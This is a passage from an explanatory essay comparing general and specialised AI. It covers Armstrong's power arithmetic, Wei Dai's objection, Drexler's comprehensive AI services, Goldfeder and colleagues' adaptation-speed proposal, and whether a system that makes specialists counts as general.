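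Armstrong suggests that a system might improve itself more easily in a narrow field, or that adding spatial ability might disrupt the balance of a mind built for social life. The example also assumes that specialists combine badly. Joining (100, 5, 5) to (5, 100, 5) gives (21, 21, 5), whose power of 2,205 is lower than either specialist's alone. A perfect connection would give (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. The discussion below the post illustrates the difficulty with Columbus's expedition. One specialist could advise on winning over royalty and another on inspecting ships, but someone would still have to decide how much time to spend on each.

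Wei Dai objected that people have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced any species with a mind specialised for them. If building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is a poor way to get good performance, people's success in these fields needs explaining. Armstrong replied that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and that a minimum of understanding and planning may be enough to achieve a lot. In that case, human success doesn't show that the benefits of still more generality would outweigh its drawbacks.

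Dai's point is good evidence that one general learner can produce many specialists, and it fits how developers now make specialised language models. It is weaker evidence about what engineers should build, because evolution had to work through animals that could survive and reproduce. Engineers could build a chess program directly, and it beats every human chess specialist.

### Drexler's services

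Drexler proposes *comprehensive AI services*, a large and growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job. The collection includes services that develop new services, so it can eventually cover any task. In his view, people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every ability. Meeting new demands requires a general ability to develop AI, but this ability can belong to the development system rather than to every product.

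Drexler sees little benefit in merging everyday work in organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations. A single system that did all three would still need separate knowledge for each, and outsiders would find it harder to see how the work was divided. With separate services, engineers can test each part, reuse the reliable ones and have independent systems check each other's work. Drexler admits that people could use such services to build dangerous general agents, and he expects someone to do so unless others actively prevent it.

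An AI service with a bounded task may still have broad knowledge. Drexler accepts that knowing a lot about the world can improve a translation system whose only task is still to translate.

Drexler was more accurate about how firms would use AI than about how developers would build it. In 2019 he found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. General language models have since shown what it can mean, and developers often start from one when they need a specialist. His case for testing bounded parts separately doesn't depend on his prediction about how AI would be built, because it applies just as well to a general model in a restricted job.

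### Measuring the speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues also want AI to specialise, but they judge a system by how fast it acquires new skills. They reject a checklist of skills because the list of possible skills is endless. Their goal, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, is a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do.

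Their proposal resembles Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they refuse to call such a system general and don't want progress measured against human performance. They think world models and a combination of different modules would help a system adapt quickly. They leave open what makes a task useful.

Speed of adaptation is hard to measure because it depends on the accuracy required. Suppose one system reaches 80 per cent accuracy on a new task in an hour and then stops improving, while another takes three hours to reach 80 per cent and ten to reach 95. The first is faster only if 80 per cent is enough. The result also depends on how much data and computing each system may use, and on whether the task is really new to it. A useful test would have to fix these conditions and report a curve of accuracy over time instead of a single speed.

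Faster adaptation would also make specialists cheaper to build. If a general system could make the $50,000 specialist for $500, the break-even point would fall from 1.09 million uses to about 11,000. Better general systems could therefore lead to more specialists, because they would be worth making for much rarer tasks.

### Is a maker of specialists general?

Drexler argues that a broad, integrated collection of services that can keep adding to itself is general artificial intelligence, whether or not it acts as a single agent. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend something similar but say that no such system should be called "general". Much of the disagreement is over that word, since both would accept a system that learns each new job as it comes up.

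In practice, a system's generality depends on how much of the work it does itself. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagines an intelligence that is excellent at making specialists and terrible at deciding which ones to make. If people have to notice the need, define the task, supply the examples and check the result, the system has one skill, turning a specification into a model. It is then a specialist in building specialists. AlphaZero's training method was similar, in that it could produce a strong player for any of three board games but had to be given the rules.

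If the system does all of this itself, and the specialists it makes count as part of it, it is a generalist by any reasonable definition, though it may be a slow one. A system that needs a week to make each specialist could help a firm plan next year's deliveries, but it would be useless to a driver who comes to a flooded road. For tasks like the driver's, the general part must be able to act before any specialist exists.
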